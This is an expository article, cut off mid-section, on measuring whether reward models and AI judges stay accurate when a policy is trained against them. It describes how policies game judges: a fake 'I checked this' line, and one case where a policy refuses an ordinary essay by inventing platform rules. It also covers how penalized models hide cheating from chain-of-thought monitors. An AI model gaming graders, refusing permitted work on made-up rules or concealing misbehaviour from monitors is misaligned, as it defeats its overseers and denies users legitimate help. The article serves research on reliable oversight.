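# Measuring whether oversight signals hold up when a policy is trained against them

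## What it means for an oversight signal to hold up under training

An oversight signal is any score or verdict on a language model's outputs that developers use to train or check the model. It may come from a person comparing two answers, a second model predicting which answer a person would prefer, or a language model instructed to grade. Developers usually measure a signal's static accuracy, which is how often it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of outputs. Training, however, produces outputs optimized to score well on the signal, and the fixed set contains no outputs of this kind. A signal holds up under training if it still separates good outputs from bad ones after the model has learned, over many updates, what scores well.

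Developers rely on such signals because much of what they want from a model has no answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives summaries of long documents, open-ended research and subjective value judgments as examples, and notes that anyone who had true labels for these would train on them. On such tasks, the developer sees little besides the rising score. Testing the signal therefore requires tasks that have a *reference measure*, the best available measure of true quality, and keeping that measure out of the reward. Kenton and colleagues use mathematics problems, where the judge supplies the reward and the known answers serve only to evaluate the result.

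### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that maps situations to actions. Here it maps prompts to outputs. One turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The policy takes a batch of prompts and produces one or several outputs for each.
2. The oversight signal scores every output.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely.
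4. The adjusted policy produces the next batch, and the signal scores that.

The problem arises at step 4. The signal was validated on outputs from the starting policy or from other models available at the time. A few hundred iterations later, it is grading text from a policy that did not exist then. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes extreme cases, in which the policy produces mathematical reasoning that readers can follow but that ends in a badly wrong answer, repeats text, switches languages, or outputs many special characters.

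Most automated signals come from either reward models or AI judges. A *reward model* is a language model with an added output that scores a response with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade another model's output. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge reads the question and the policy's visible solution, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Six favourable votes give the policy a reward of 0.75.

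*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is training on a model of human preferences. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations, then train a reward model on labelers' choices, then run reinforcement learning to maximize the reward model's score. The method works even though the signal is imperfect. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When AI feedback replaces human preferences, the procedure is called RLAIF.

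Many developers use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) for step 3. PPO compares each output's reward with a prediction from a second network, the critic, and raises the probability of outputs whose reward exceeds the prediction. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, PPO also clips the ratio between an output's new and old probability, which removes the incentive for a very large update. Clipping doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many updates.

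*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an alternative, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which removes the critic, a network typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes each output's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training moves the policy toward outputs with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one.

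Lambert reports that most RLHF set-ups also subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. They use the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference. The penalty slows this drift but does not show whether it leads toward better answers or toward the signal's mistakes.

### A judge that errs on 2% of outputs

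Suppose an AI judge marks answers as right or wrong, and someone validates it on 1,000 outputs from the starting policy, ten for each of 100 prompts. The policy gets all ten outputs right on the 60 easy prompts and all ten wrong on the 40 hard ones. The judge accepts every right output. It also accepts 20 of the 400 wrong ones, one on each of 20 hard prompts, because they happen to end with a confident claim to have checked the result. These 20 errors are 2% of all outputs, so the judge's static accuracy is 98%.

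Suppose we now train the policy with GRPO. On each easy prompt, all ten outputs earn the same reward, so none scores above the group average and the policy learns nothing from them. The same is true of the 20 hard prompts on which the judge rejects every output. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) states that when all or none of the samples for a prompt succeed, every advantage is zero and there is no gradient apart from the KL penalty.

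That leaves the 20 prompts on which the judge made a mistake. In each of these groups the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the wrongly accepted output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 3, and each of the nine rejected outputs gets −0.33. All of the training signal therefore comes from this 2%. Discarding samples with zero advantage would not help either. The training set-up in *Rewarding the Unlikely* collects samples with nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full. Applied here, it would fill every batch with the judge's mistakes and the rejected outputs from the same groups.

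If the policy then picks up the trick in its general form and closes every answer with the confident line, the judge accepts everything:

| | Starting policy | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs, of 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Outputs the judge accepts | 620 | 1,000 |
| Judge's accuracy | 98% | 60% |
| False-positive rate (share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts) | 5% | 100% |
| True-positive rate (share of right outputs that the judge accepts) | 100% | 100% |
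| Discrimination (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) | 0.95 | 0 |

The judge has stayed the same, but the outputs have changed so that its verdict now carries no information. The policy's average reward has risen from 0.62 to 1, although it solves no more problems than before. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward through the signal's errors instead of doing the task. They would call it *overoptimization* if the number of right outputs had fallen while the reward kept rising.

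This example was constructed to show the failure. A real batch contains many moderately difficult prompts, on which some outputs are rewarded for being correct, and those push the policy in the right direction. If training had made all 620 accepted outputs more frequent by the same factor, only about 3% of them (20 in 620) would be wrong, which would be tolerable. The damage depends on how much easier the trick is for the policy than the task, which a count of errors on ordinary outputs does not measure.

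Static accuracy is still informative. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) hypothesized that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, and they found what they call weak evidence for this. It therefore makes sense to screen out signals with poor static accuracy before a training run, but the signals that pass still need to be tested in one.

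### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version, which Gao and colleagues quote, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, attributes the effect to a slight difference between the stated aim and the real one, which is harmless in typical cases but grows as optimization gets stronger.

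*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky noise, and the result falls short of the measured value. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the relation seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout a reward model's training data, but the policy then writes answers far longer than any of those. In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention raises the measure without advancing the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure, as in the possibly apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred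 cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The variants often occur together. The judge in the example above fails in the causal way, assuming its trust in the confident line was reasonable at first. Authors who check their work tend to say so, but a policy can say the same without checking.

### Three standards for a signal

Write acc(π) for the signal's accuracy on outputs from a policy π, and π₀ for the starting policy. Static accuracy is acc(π₀). *Robustness to optimization* concerns acc(π) for the policies that training on the signal actually reaches from π₀, with a stated algorithm and up to a stated amount of *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard somebody has selected or trained the outputs to score well. A *worst-case guarantee* concerns the lowest value of acc(π) over every policy there could be. (Accuracy is a stand-in here. Discrimination, or any other measure of agreement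 with the reference measure, would do as well.)

Static accuracy is enough for a researcher who wants a judge to compare two finished models on a benchmark, provided neither model was trained on that judge or a close relative of it. Measuring it takes one labeled set. Static accuracy can stop being enough even without training, because using the judge to select outputs also puts it under optimization pressure. This happens in *best-of-n*, where a researcher draws, for example, 100 outputs per prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

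A developer needs a signal to be robust to optimization if they use it as a reward or take a rising score as proof of rising quality. Kenton and colleagues explain that without ground truth, nobody can measure when true accuracy peaked and go back to that version of the model, so the developer has to count on training to settle at a good policy and stay there. People who grade outputs by hand need this robustness as much as those who build reward models, since earlier work, which they cite, found that RLHF can make factually flawed answers more convincing. A claim of robustness can be checked only if it states its conditions, for example that a judge kept its discrimination while GRPO moved a particular policy a given number of nats from its start.

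No number of training runs can establish a worst-case guarantee, because it is a claim about all policies, and for signals that are themselves neural networks the claim is very probably false. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have found adversarial examples, inputs built to produce errors, in all kinds of neural networks. A policy that produced only such inputs would defeat the signal, even if no training process would ever lead to that policy. People have good reason to want the guarantee if they cannot tolerate a single accepted failure, for example because the verdict alone decides whether code goes into a critical system, or if they expect future policies to be far better at finding flaws than any policy available for the test. But nearly every learned signal would fail this standard, including the useful ones, so it would not help a developer choose between them. Robustness to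 optimization does help with that choice, and it is a stricter standard than accuracy on a fixed test set but weaker than safety against every possible policy.

### Pressure from ordinary training, not deliberate deception

The test covers the pressure that ordinary training puts on the signal. When the policy happens to produce an output that scores better than it should, the update makes similar outputs more common, so training can find the signal's errors without the policy planning to exploit them. A policy that recognized the test and behaved well only until it ended would be a different problem, because its results could look the same as those of a policy that would keep behaving well.

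Gao and colleagues exclude deliberate manipulation of the reward model from their results. They did not expect their policies, which were GPT-3-series models, to be capable of it, and they warn that the regularities they found may break down once models are. Their judgment was about the models of 2022 and does not automatically apply to stronger ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant use "adversarial" broadly, to include agents who merely respond to an incentive, such as the cobra breeders. In this sense, much everyday reward hacking is adversarial too. A training test covers this kind of reward hacking because the incentive operates during the run and its effects show up in the outputs. But a signal that passes may still fail against a policy whose behavior depends on whether it is being tested, since the test does not cover such policies.

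## Choosing what to check the signal against, and what to measure

A training test compares the oversight signal with a reference measure at several points in a run. If the policy's outputs come to fool both, the two still agree and the test misses the failure. Researchers therefore have to weigh what a reference costs and which tasks it covers against how hard it is to fool.

### Candidates for a reference measure

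Where a task has an answer key, the key is usually the best choice. The equivalent for code is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the policy's code and check the results. Both take little enough compute to use on every output, and persuasive writing has no effect on them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) includes a fluent solution to a grade-school math problem in which every step is correct except the last sum. The policy answered 31 instead of the key's 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the solution.

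Answer keys also introduce errors. A program has to find the final answer in the output before comparing it with the key, and it can misread the answer if training changes how the policy writes it. Wang checked 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the key had rejected, all from runs in which the format had drifted. The program had misread 17 of them (5.7%), and 12 of the 17 came from a single pairing of policy and judge. Such misreadings make a judge appear to be fooled more often than it is. A key also ignores the reasoning, so a right number reached by a wrong argument counts as right. Unit tests cover only the inputs their author thought of.

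Essays and advice have no answer key, so researchers usually treat a larger model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a large reward model in place of human raters. A larger model can label any number of outputs at any checkpoint and apply the same standard to all of them. Researchers can also train the smaller signal on the larger model's labels, so that both are meant to measure the same thing. But this kind of experiment measures agreement with the larger model, which reflects quality only as long as the larger model can still accurately score the strange outputs that training produces.

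Judgments from experts who have unlimited time and can run code or look things up come closest to what most developers care about. Experts need the time because hurried raters fall back on how an answer reads. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, cites earlier evidence that people, like reward models, can prefer a convincingly written response to a correct one. Experts also disagree with each other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human evaluation as the truth by assuming that people agree or that a protocol fixed in advance settles their disagreements. Because experts are slow and expensive, they are better suited to grading a few hundred outputs at a few checkpoints than to grading continuously.

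The last candidate is a judge from a different model family, which costs little and works on any task. Such a judge should make different mistakes from the training judge, but the two can still share some. As Zhou's Qwen policy learned to get wrong answers past its own judge, judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted a growing share of them. Disagreement between such a judge and the training signal is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that the signal is holding up.

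### Carrying results over from tasks that have a key

The signals that most need testing are used on tasks without an answer key, so researchers test a judge on a task that has one, such as mathematics, and then have to argue that the result carries over to tasks such as summarizing long documents. To support that argument, they need to show that the judge has similar static accuracy on both tasks, and also that its errors are about as easy for the policy to find and about as well rewarded compared with doing the task properly.

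Even the static part often fails to carry over. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the discrimination of the same judges on exam-style questions from two subjects in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a discrimination of 0.64 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. The intervals are wide (0.03 to 0.34 for the 0.18 figure), but the drop from 0.64 to 0.18 is far larger than the noise. None of these models had trained against the judge. The change came from the subject and from which model wrote the answers.

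The benchmark's difficulty also matters, because people want oversight signals most for problems at the edge of what a policy can do, and an easy benchmark leaves those problems out. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing an answer key. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the average estimate was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. This result comes from one training run on mathematics with a small policy, so the size of the error may not generalize.

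There are three ways to narrow the gap between the test tasks and the target task. One is *sandwiching*, which Kenton and colleagues trace to earlier work on overseeing capable models. In sandwiching, a less expert group uses a model to try to match the performance of a more expert group. In a training test, a weak judge would supply the reward, and the experts' labels would stay hidden until the evaluation. The second is to run the test on several tasks that have answer keys and are as different from each other as possible. If judge X holds up better than judge Y on mathematics but worse on code, there are no grounds to predict which will hold up better on a third task. The third and most direct is to have experts label a sample of the final policy's outputs on the target task. A hundred labels won't give a full curve, but they will show whether the judge's verdicts still track the experts'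 labels on that task.

### A case in which training fooled the reference

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a larger model, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, as the reference for open-ended tasks. The reference scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 scored examples to fine-tune Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning and scores (distillation), then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference's.

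Reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the reference about equally well on 738 held-out examples. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect agreement. The 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, and the reasoning judges scored 85.9 (4B) and 89.3 (8B). Someone choosing a judge by its agreement on this fixed set would have preferred the 14B non-reasoning judge to the 4B reasoning judge.

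The judges then supplied the reward for GRPO training of three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reference, gpt-oss-120b, graded checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts. Under the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their reference score collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak in the reference score, but none prevented it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the 14B judge. A list of grading criteria for each prompt also failed to prevent it, although the criteria had raised the 14B judge's static agreement to 89.7.

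Under the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. By the experiment's standard, these judges had held up.

The researchers then read the outputs. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The Llama policy, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It added an end-of-response marker, a note that the response had correctly refused, and an invented set of rules that banned essays, personal development plans and text of any specified length. gpt-oss-120b judged the refusal correct and gave the response a 9. The policy used the same strategy consistently across the 100 or so examples they inspected.

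The reference's instructions already contained a rule to give very low marks to content designed to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in the training, when it compared pairs of responses on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. On the hard prompts, mostly software and mathematics questions, it scored only 39%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 86% on the hard prompts with similar tricks, so checkable content may not make a task safer. The Qwen policies did less well on the benchmark,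 which the researchers attribute to differences between the base models.

Distillation may partly explain why the reference failed together with the reasoning judges and not with the others. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without the distillation step. The 4B version agreed with the reference almost as well as its distilled counterpart (85.1 against 85.9), yet its policies fooled only the judge they trained on, and their reference scores stayed low. The researchers conclude that access to the reference's reasoning makes a judge more effective. Given what the high-scoring outputs looked like, it is also plausible that the distilled judges had copied the reference's blind spots, so policies that exploited errors in the small judge exploited the same errors in the large one. If so, using the reference to teach the signal makes the reference less useful for testing it. Distillation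 can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 taught none of these judges and was fooled too.

A person would have spotted the failure within a minute, and reading twenty outputs at each checkpoint takes very little effort. But this won't catch every failure, since many readers would miss the wrong sum in Wang's example.

### The measures and what each one misses

Suppose now that the reference is sound and marks each output as right or wrong. Let A be the policy's true accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. The judge accepts right outputs at the true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong outputs at the false-positive rate (FPR). Its acceptance rate must then be

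acceptance = A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR

With A = 0.60, TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.20, the judge accepts 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 of all outputs. If the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, the policy's average reward is also 0.62.

Now let the reward rise to 0.76 during training. The identity allows for two very different explanations:

| | Start | The policy improves | The policy fools the judge |
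|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (A) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Acceptance | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gap (acceptance minus A) | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Discrimination (TPR minus FPR) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

In both cases, the reward rises by the same amount and the true-positive rate stays at 0.90. The other measures in the table differ between the two cases, but each has weaknesses.

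**Gap between score and reference.** Zhou's main measure is the gap between the average score and the average reference, which is simple to compute but lets opposite errors cancel. At the start of the example, the gap is only 0.02, but the judge is wrong on 14% of outputs. It accepts 8% that are wrong and rejects 6% that are right. Zhou also notes that the gap can never exceed 1 − A, because a judge can't wrongly accept more outputs than the policy gets wrong. If the policy is right 95% of the time, the gap is at most 0.05 even for a useless judge. Subtraction is meaningless for a reward model because its scores have no natural unit, so researchers look at whether score and reference move in the same direction.

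**False-positive and true-positive rates.** Call right outputs that the judge accepts true positives (TP) and those it rejects false negatives (FN). Wrong outputs that it accepts are false positives (FP), and those it rejects are true negatives (TN). Then

TPR = TP / (TP + FN) and FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

The false-positive rate is the measure closest to what training exploits, but it is not very informative on its own, because a judge that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero. If the judge gives graded scores, the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts also depend on the acceptance threshold. Wang therefore sets the threshold before training so that the judge accepts 80% of right answers, then tracks the false-positive rate at that threshold.

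The rate can also rise without the policy learning to exploit the judge. As the policy learns to solve the easier problems, its remaining wrong outputs come from harder ones, on which the judge may always have been worse. A control run that uses the answer key as the reward shows how much of the rise comes from this shift.

**Discrimination.** *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for choosing judges, under its older name, Youden's J. (Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it carries the same information.) The paper shows that if a judge has the same error rates on two models, the difference in their acceptance rates is J times the difference in their true accuracy. In the table, J is 0.70, so an improvement of 0.20 in accuracy appears as an improvement of 0.14 in acceptance.

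Unlike accuracy, J does not depend on the share of outputs that are right. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses. The second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because harmless responses are so common, but the first has a higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

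J does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. A judge with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of zero has the same J as the judge at the start of the example, but it is probably much safer as a reward because the sample contains no wrongly accepted outputs that training could make more frequent. A test should therefore report both rates along with J.

**Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).** This is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth when both are coded as 0 and 1:

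MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

At the start of the example, the 1,000 outputs include 540 true positives, 60 false negatives, 80 false positives and 320 true negatives, so the measure is 0.71. Kenton and colleagues track this measure through training and define reward hacking as a decline in it. They chose it because it uses all four counts and is less distorted than accuracy when the numbers of right and wrong outputs are unequal.

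It still suffers somewhat. The formula can be rearranged to

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √(A(1 − A) / (p(1 − p))), where p is the acceptance rate.

So MCC changes with A even when the judge's error rates stay the same. In the table it falls from 0.71 to 0.66 only because the policy became more accurate, and at an accuracy of 0.95 it would be 0.45. This probably does not undermine Kenton and colleagues' result. Their policies' accuracy ranged from roughly 65% to 75%, where the effect is about 0.02 at these error rates. In their baseline, MCC also kept falling as accuracy fell, whereas this effect would have raised it.

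Statisticians disagree about which of the two to prefer. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) argues for MCC, contrary to Collot and colleagues. MCC has an advantage for a single checkpoint because it also reflects how often an accepted output is right. Discrimination is easier to interpret over a training run, because training is meant to change A. MCC is also undefined when the judge accepts everything, which is the end state of severe hacking, though by convention it is set to zero.

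**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to graded scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. It needs no threshold, which suits reward models and judges that report a probability. For the same reason, it doesn't measure performance at the threshold in use.

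A more serious problem in this setting is that AUC usually pools outputs from all prompts. A judge that gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one could have a high AUC, since most right answers belong to easy questions. But GRPO compares outputs only with others for the same prompt, where this judge's scores are identical and so give no information. Computing AUC within each prompt and then averaging avoids the problem.

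A good AUC before training also doesn't guarantee much about what happens once training starts. Two of Wang's judges had nearly the same AUC, about 0.70, on the same policy's answers, but hacking took hold after about 18 steps with one and 34 with the other.

Agreement coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha have a different limitation, which is that they measure how consistently two raters label the same items without treating either rater as correct. Collot and colleagues add that the correction for chance can lower these coefficients toward zero when one class is rare, even if the judge does well on that class.

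### Why one calibration at the start is not enough

Reference labels cost money, and the identity above seems to offer a way to save them. Solving it for A gives

A = (acceptance − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Measuring the judge's two error rates only once, before training, is not enough to calculate true accuracy from later acceptance rates, because training changes the error rates. Lee and colleagues recommend calculating accuracy this way for ordinary evaluations and show that the estimate remains unbiased when the evaluated outputs differ from the calibration set, but their result requires the judge's error rates to stay the same. At the start of the example, the formula gives the correct accuracy, (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60. For the policy that fools the judge, the formula with the old rates gives (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.80, a 20-point improvement that did not occur.

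The correction can fail even without training against the judge. In one comparison of two models, Fiedler found that applying the judge's error rates on one model to both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler explains that such mistakes grow in proportion to 1/J, so the correction becomes less reliable as the judge becomes less able to discriminate.

A training test therefore needs fresh reference labels at each checkpoint. The simplest way to use them is to count the right outputs in a random sample. With 200 labels, this gives A to within about 7 percentage points (a 95% interval). The variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives the same margin for the example's numbers, with 100 right and 100 wrong labeled outputs and unlimited judge verdicts. PPI++, which Fiedler also tests, is more precise. It adjusts the share of right outputs in the labeled sample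 according to how far the judge's acceptance rate on that sample differs from its rate on a larger set of the same policy's outputs. With the example's numbers and unlimited judge verdicts, 200 random labels give a margin of about 5 points, though the advantage shrinks as the judge's verdicts become less correlated with the truth. The random sample also yields both error rates for the current policy. If 80 of the 200 outputs are wrong, the false-positive rate has a margin of about 9 points, small enough to detect a rise from 0.20 to 0.55 but not one from 0.20 to 0.25.

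### Keeping some signals out of training

A developer with several signals has to decide which ones to train on. Once a signal has been used as the reward, it is no longer independent evidence about the policy, because training selects for high scores whether or not they are accurate.

Suppose 20 training recipes produce 4 good policies and 16 bad ones, and a judge passes 90% of good policies and 20% of bad ones. If the developer uses the judge only after training, it passes on average 3.6 good policies and 3.2 bad ones, so 53% of the policies that pass are good, up from 20% before filtering. If every recipe had instead used the judge as part of the reward, and every policy had learned to satisfy it, all 20 would pass and the share would still be 20%. This assumes that the judge's reward made none of the bad policies good. The dispute described below is mainly about whether that assumption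 is fair.

A held-out measure can be more or less independent of training. Repeatedly using it to choose the best checkpoint makes it slightly less independent, because the choice selects for high scores on that measure. Wang warns that each of the largest accuracy gains in the study is a maximum over 20 to 25 evaluations. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of labeled problems and reporting its accuracy on another avoids this problem. A signal that never entered training can also be too closely related to one that did, as GPT-4.1's verdicts on Liu and colleagues' policies showed.

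The sharpest disagreement is about the *chain of thought*, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Developers can have a second model monitor this text for signs of cheating. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalizing what such a monitor catches can teach a model to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Opponents of training on these monitors argue that the chain of thought is the best held-out evidence available. Current models seem unable to do much long, step-by-step planning without writing it down, so a dangerous plan would probably be visible there, as long as nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look good. Opponents consider a held-out measurement a basic requirement of machine learning and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to give it up. They also fear that developers will gradually erode this evidence by training on the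 monitor to fix minor product faults, and won't have it when a serious case arises. They expect that, by default, heavy optimization against any detector will leave the misbehavior in place but make the detector miss it.

Those more open to it reply that all such training already relies on imperfect stand-ins for good behavior, including every judge that grades final answers, so developers have to decide which stand-ins to train on and which to keep out of training. If several monitors are strong and fail in different ways, training may produce good behavior more easily than behavior that deceives all of them at once. They also argue that penalizing each detected offence is the method that most directly rewards concealment. A developer could instead work out which principle the model violated and train it on examples that follow that principle, or reward reasoning only for being readable,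 which need not conflict with the reward for the answer. They add that a rule against training on anything that resembles good reasoning might make good reasoning harder to obtain.

The two sides disagree mainly about how likely it is that a model which stops triggering the monitor has stopped misbehaving. The monitor used in training can't settle this, and the more cautious advocates of such training accept that some detectors should be kept out of training. The opponents' case is strongest where there is no good substitute for the chain of thought. If a developer has a second detector, training on the first is easier to defend, provided someone has checked that the two fail on different outputs. Zhou's and Liu's results suggest that using detectors from different model families is not enough to ensure this.

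## Applying optimization pressure and fitting the curve

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for training tests of reward models in 2022, and most later tests follow the same steps:

1. Freeze the signal. A reward model keeps its weights, and an AI judge keeps its model version, instructions and sampling settings.
2. Optimize the policy's outputs against the signal, either by best-of-n or by training. The reference measure stays out of the reward.
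3. Save checkpoints along the way, including the untouched starting policy. With best-of-n, each value of n takes the place of a checkpoint.
4. Have every checkpoint answer the same held-out prompts, and score the answers with both the signal and the reference.
5. Plot the two average scores against the amount of pressure.

Gao and colleagues shifted every curve to put the starting policy at zero, and they expressed the reference score in standard deviations. In their runs the reference score rose with the signal's score at first, then flattened and fell while the signal's score kept rising.

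### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the reference in place of human raters. They sampled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy and marked the response that the 6B model scored higher in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10,000 pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which were the signals under test.

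The policies were GPT-3-series models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The researchers optimized them with best-of-n and with PPO, and left out the KL penalty except in the runs that studied it.

The smooth curves in the paper are averages over many prompts, and single prompts look much rougher. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the reference scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the reference score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, which the reference scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. A handful of prompts is therefore too few to locate a peak, and even the reference sometimes scores a wrong answer above a right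 one.

### Measuring the pressure in nats

To estimate a trained checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting policy, researchers sample outputs from the checkpoint. They subtract each output's log-probability under the starting policy from its log-probability under the checkpoint, then average the differences. At 20 nats, a typical output is about e²⁰, or roughly 500 million, times as likely under the checkpoint as under the starting policy.

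For best-of-n there is a formula. Give each possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower on the signal. Under the starting policy, u is uniform. The best of n outputs ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the rank of the selected output has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density under best-of-n:

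KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u

The average of log u under this density is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

A single pool of N outputs is enough to estimate the whole best-of-n curve up to n = N. When the outputs are sorted from lowest to highest signal score, the output in place i is the best of n randomly chosen ones with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing the reference scores weighted by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the expected reference score for each n. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind, which is much less noisy than repeatedly drawing n outputs.

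*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a policy that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with 1 scoring higher. Best-of-n can at most make the policy always output 1, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original policy, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. This condition usually holds for long free-form answers but not for one-word answers.

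The derivation also assumes that no two outputs tie, which matters for AI judges that only accept or reject. Suppose such a judge accepts 62% of the outputs for a prompt. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking can at most restrict the policy to that 62%, however large n is, which gives a KL divergence from the original policy of log(1/0.62), or 0.48 nats. Testing a pass/fail judge at n = 1,000 therefore applies very little optimization pressure. A stronger test needs graded scores or a policy trained against the judge.

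### The two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like a distance. They tried several formulas for the reference score R and settled on one for each method. In both, a describes the early gain and b describes how strongly the curve bends down. (They don't expect the RL formula to hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

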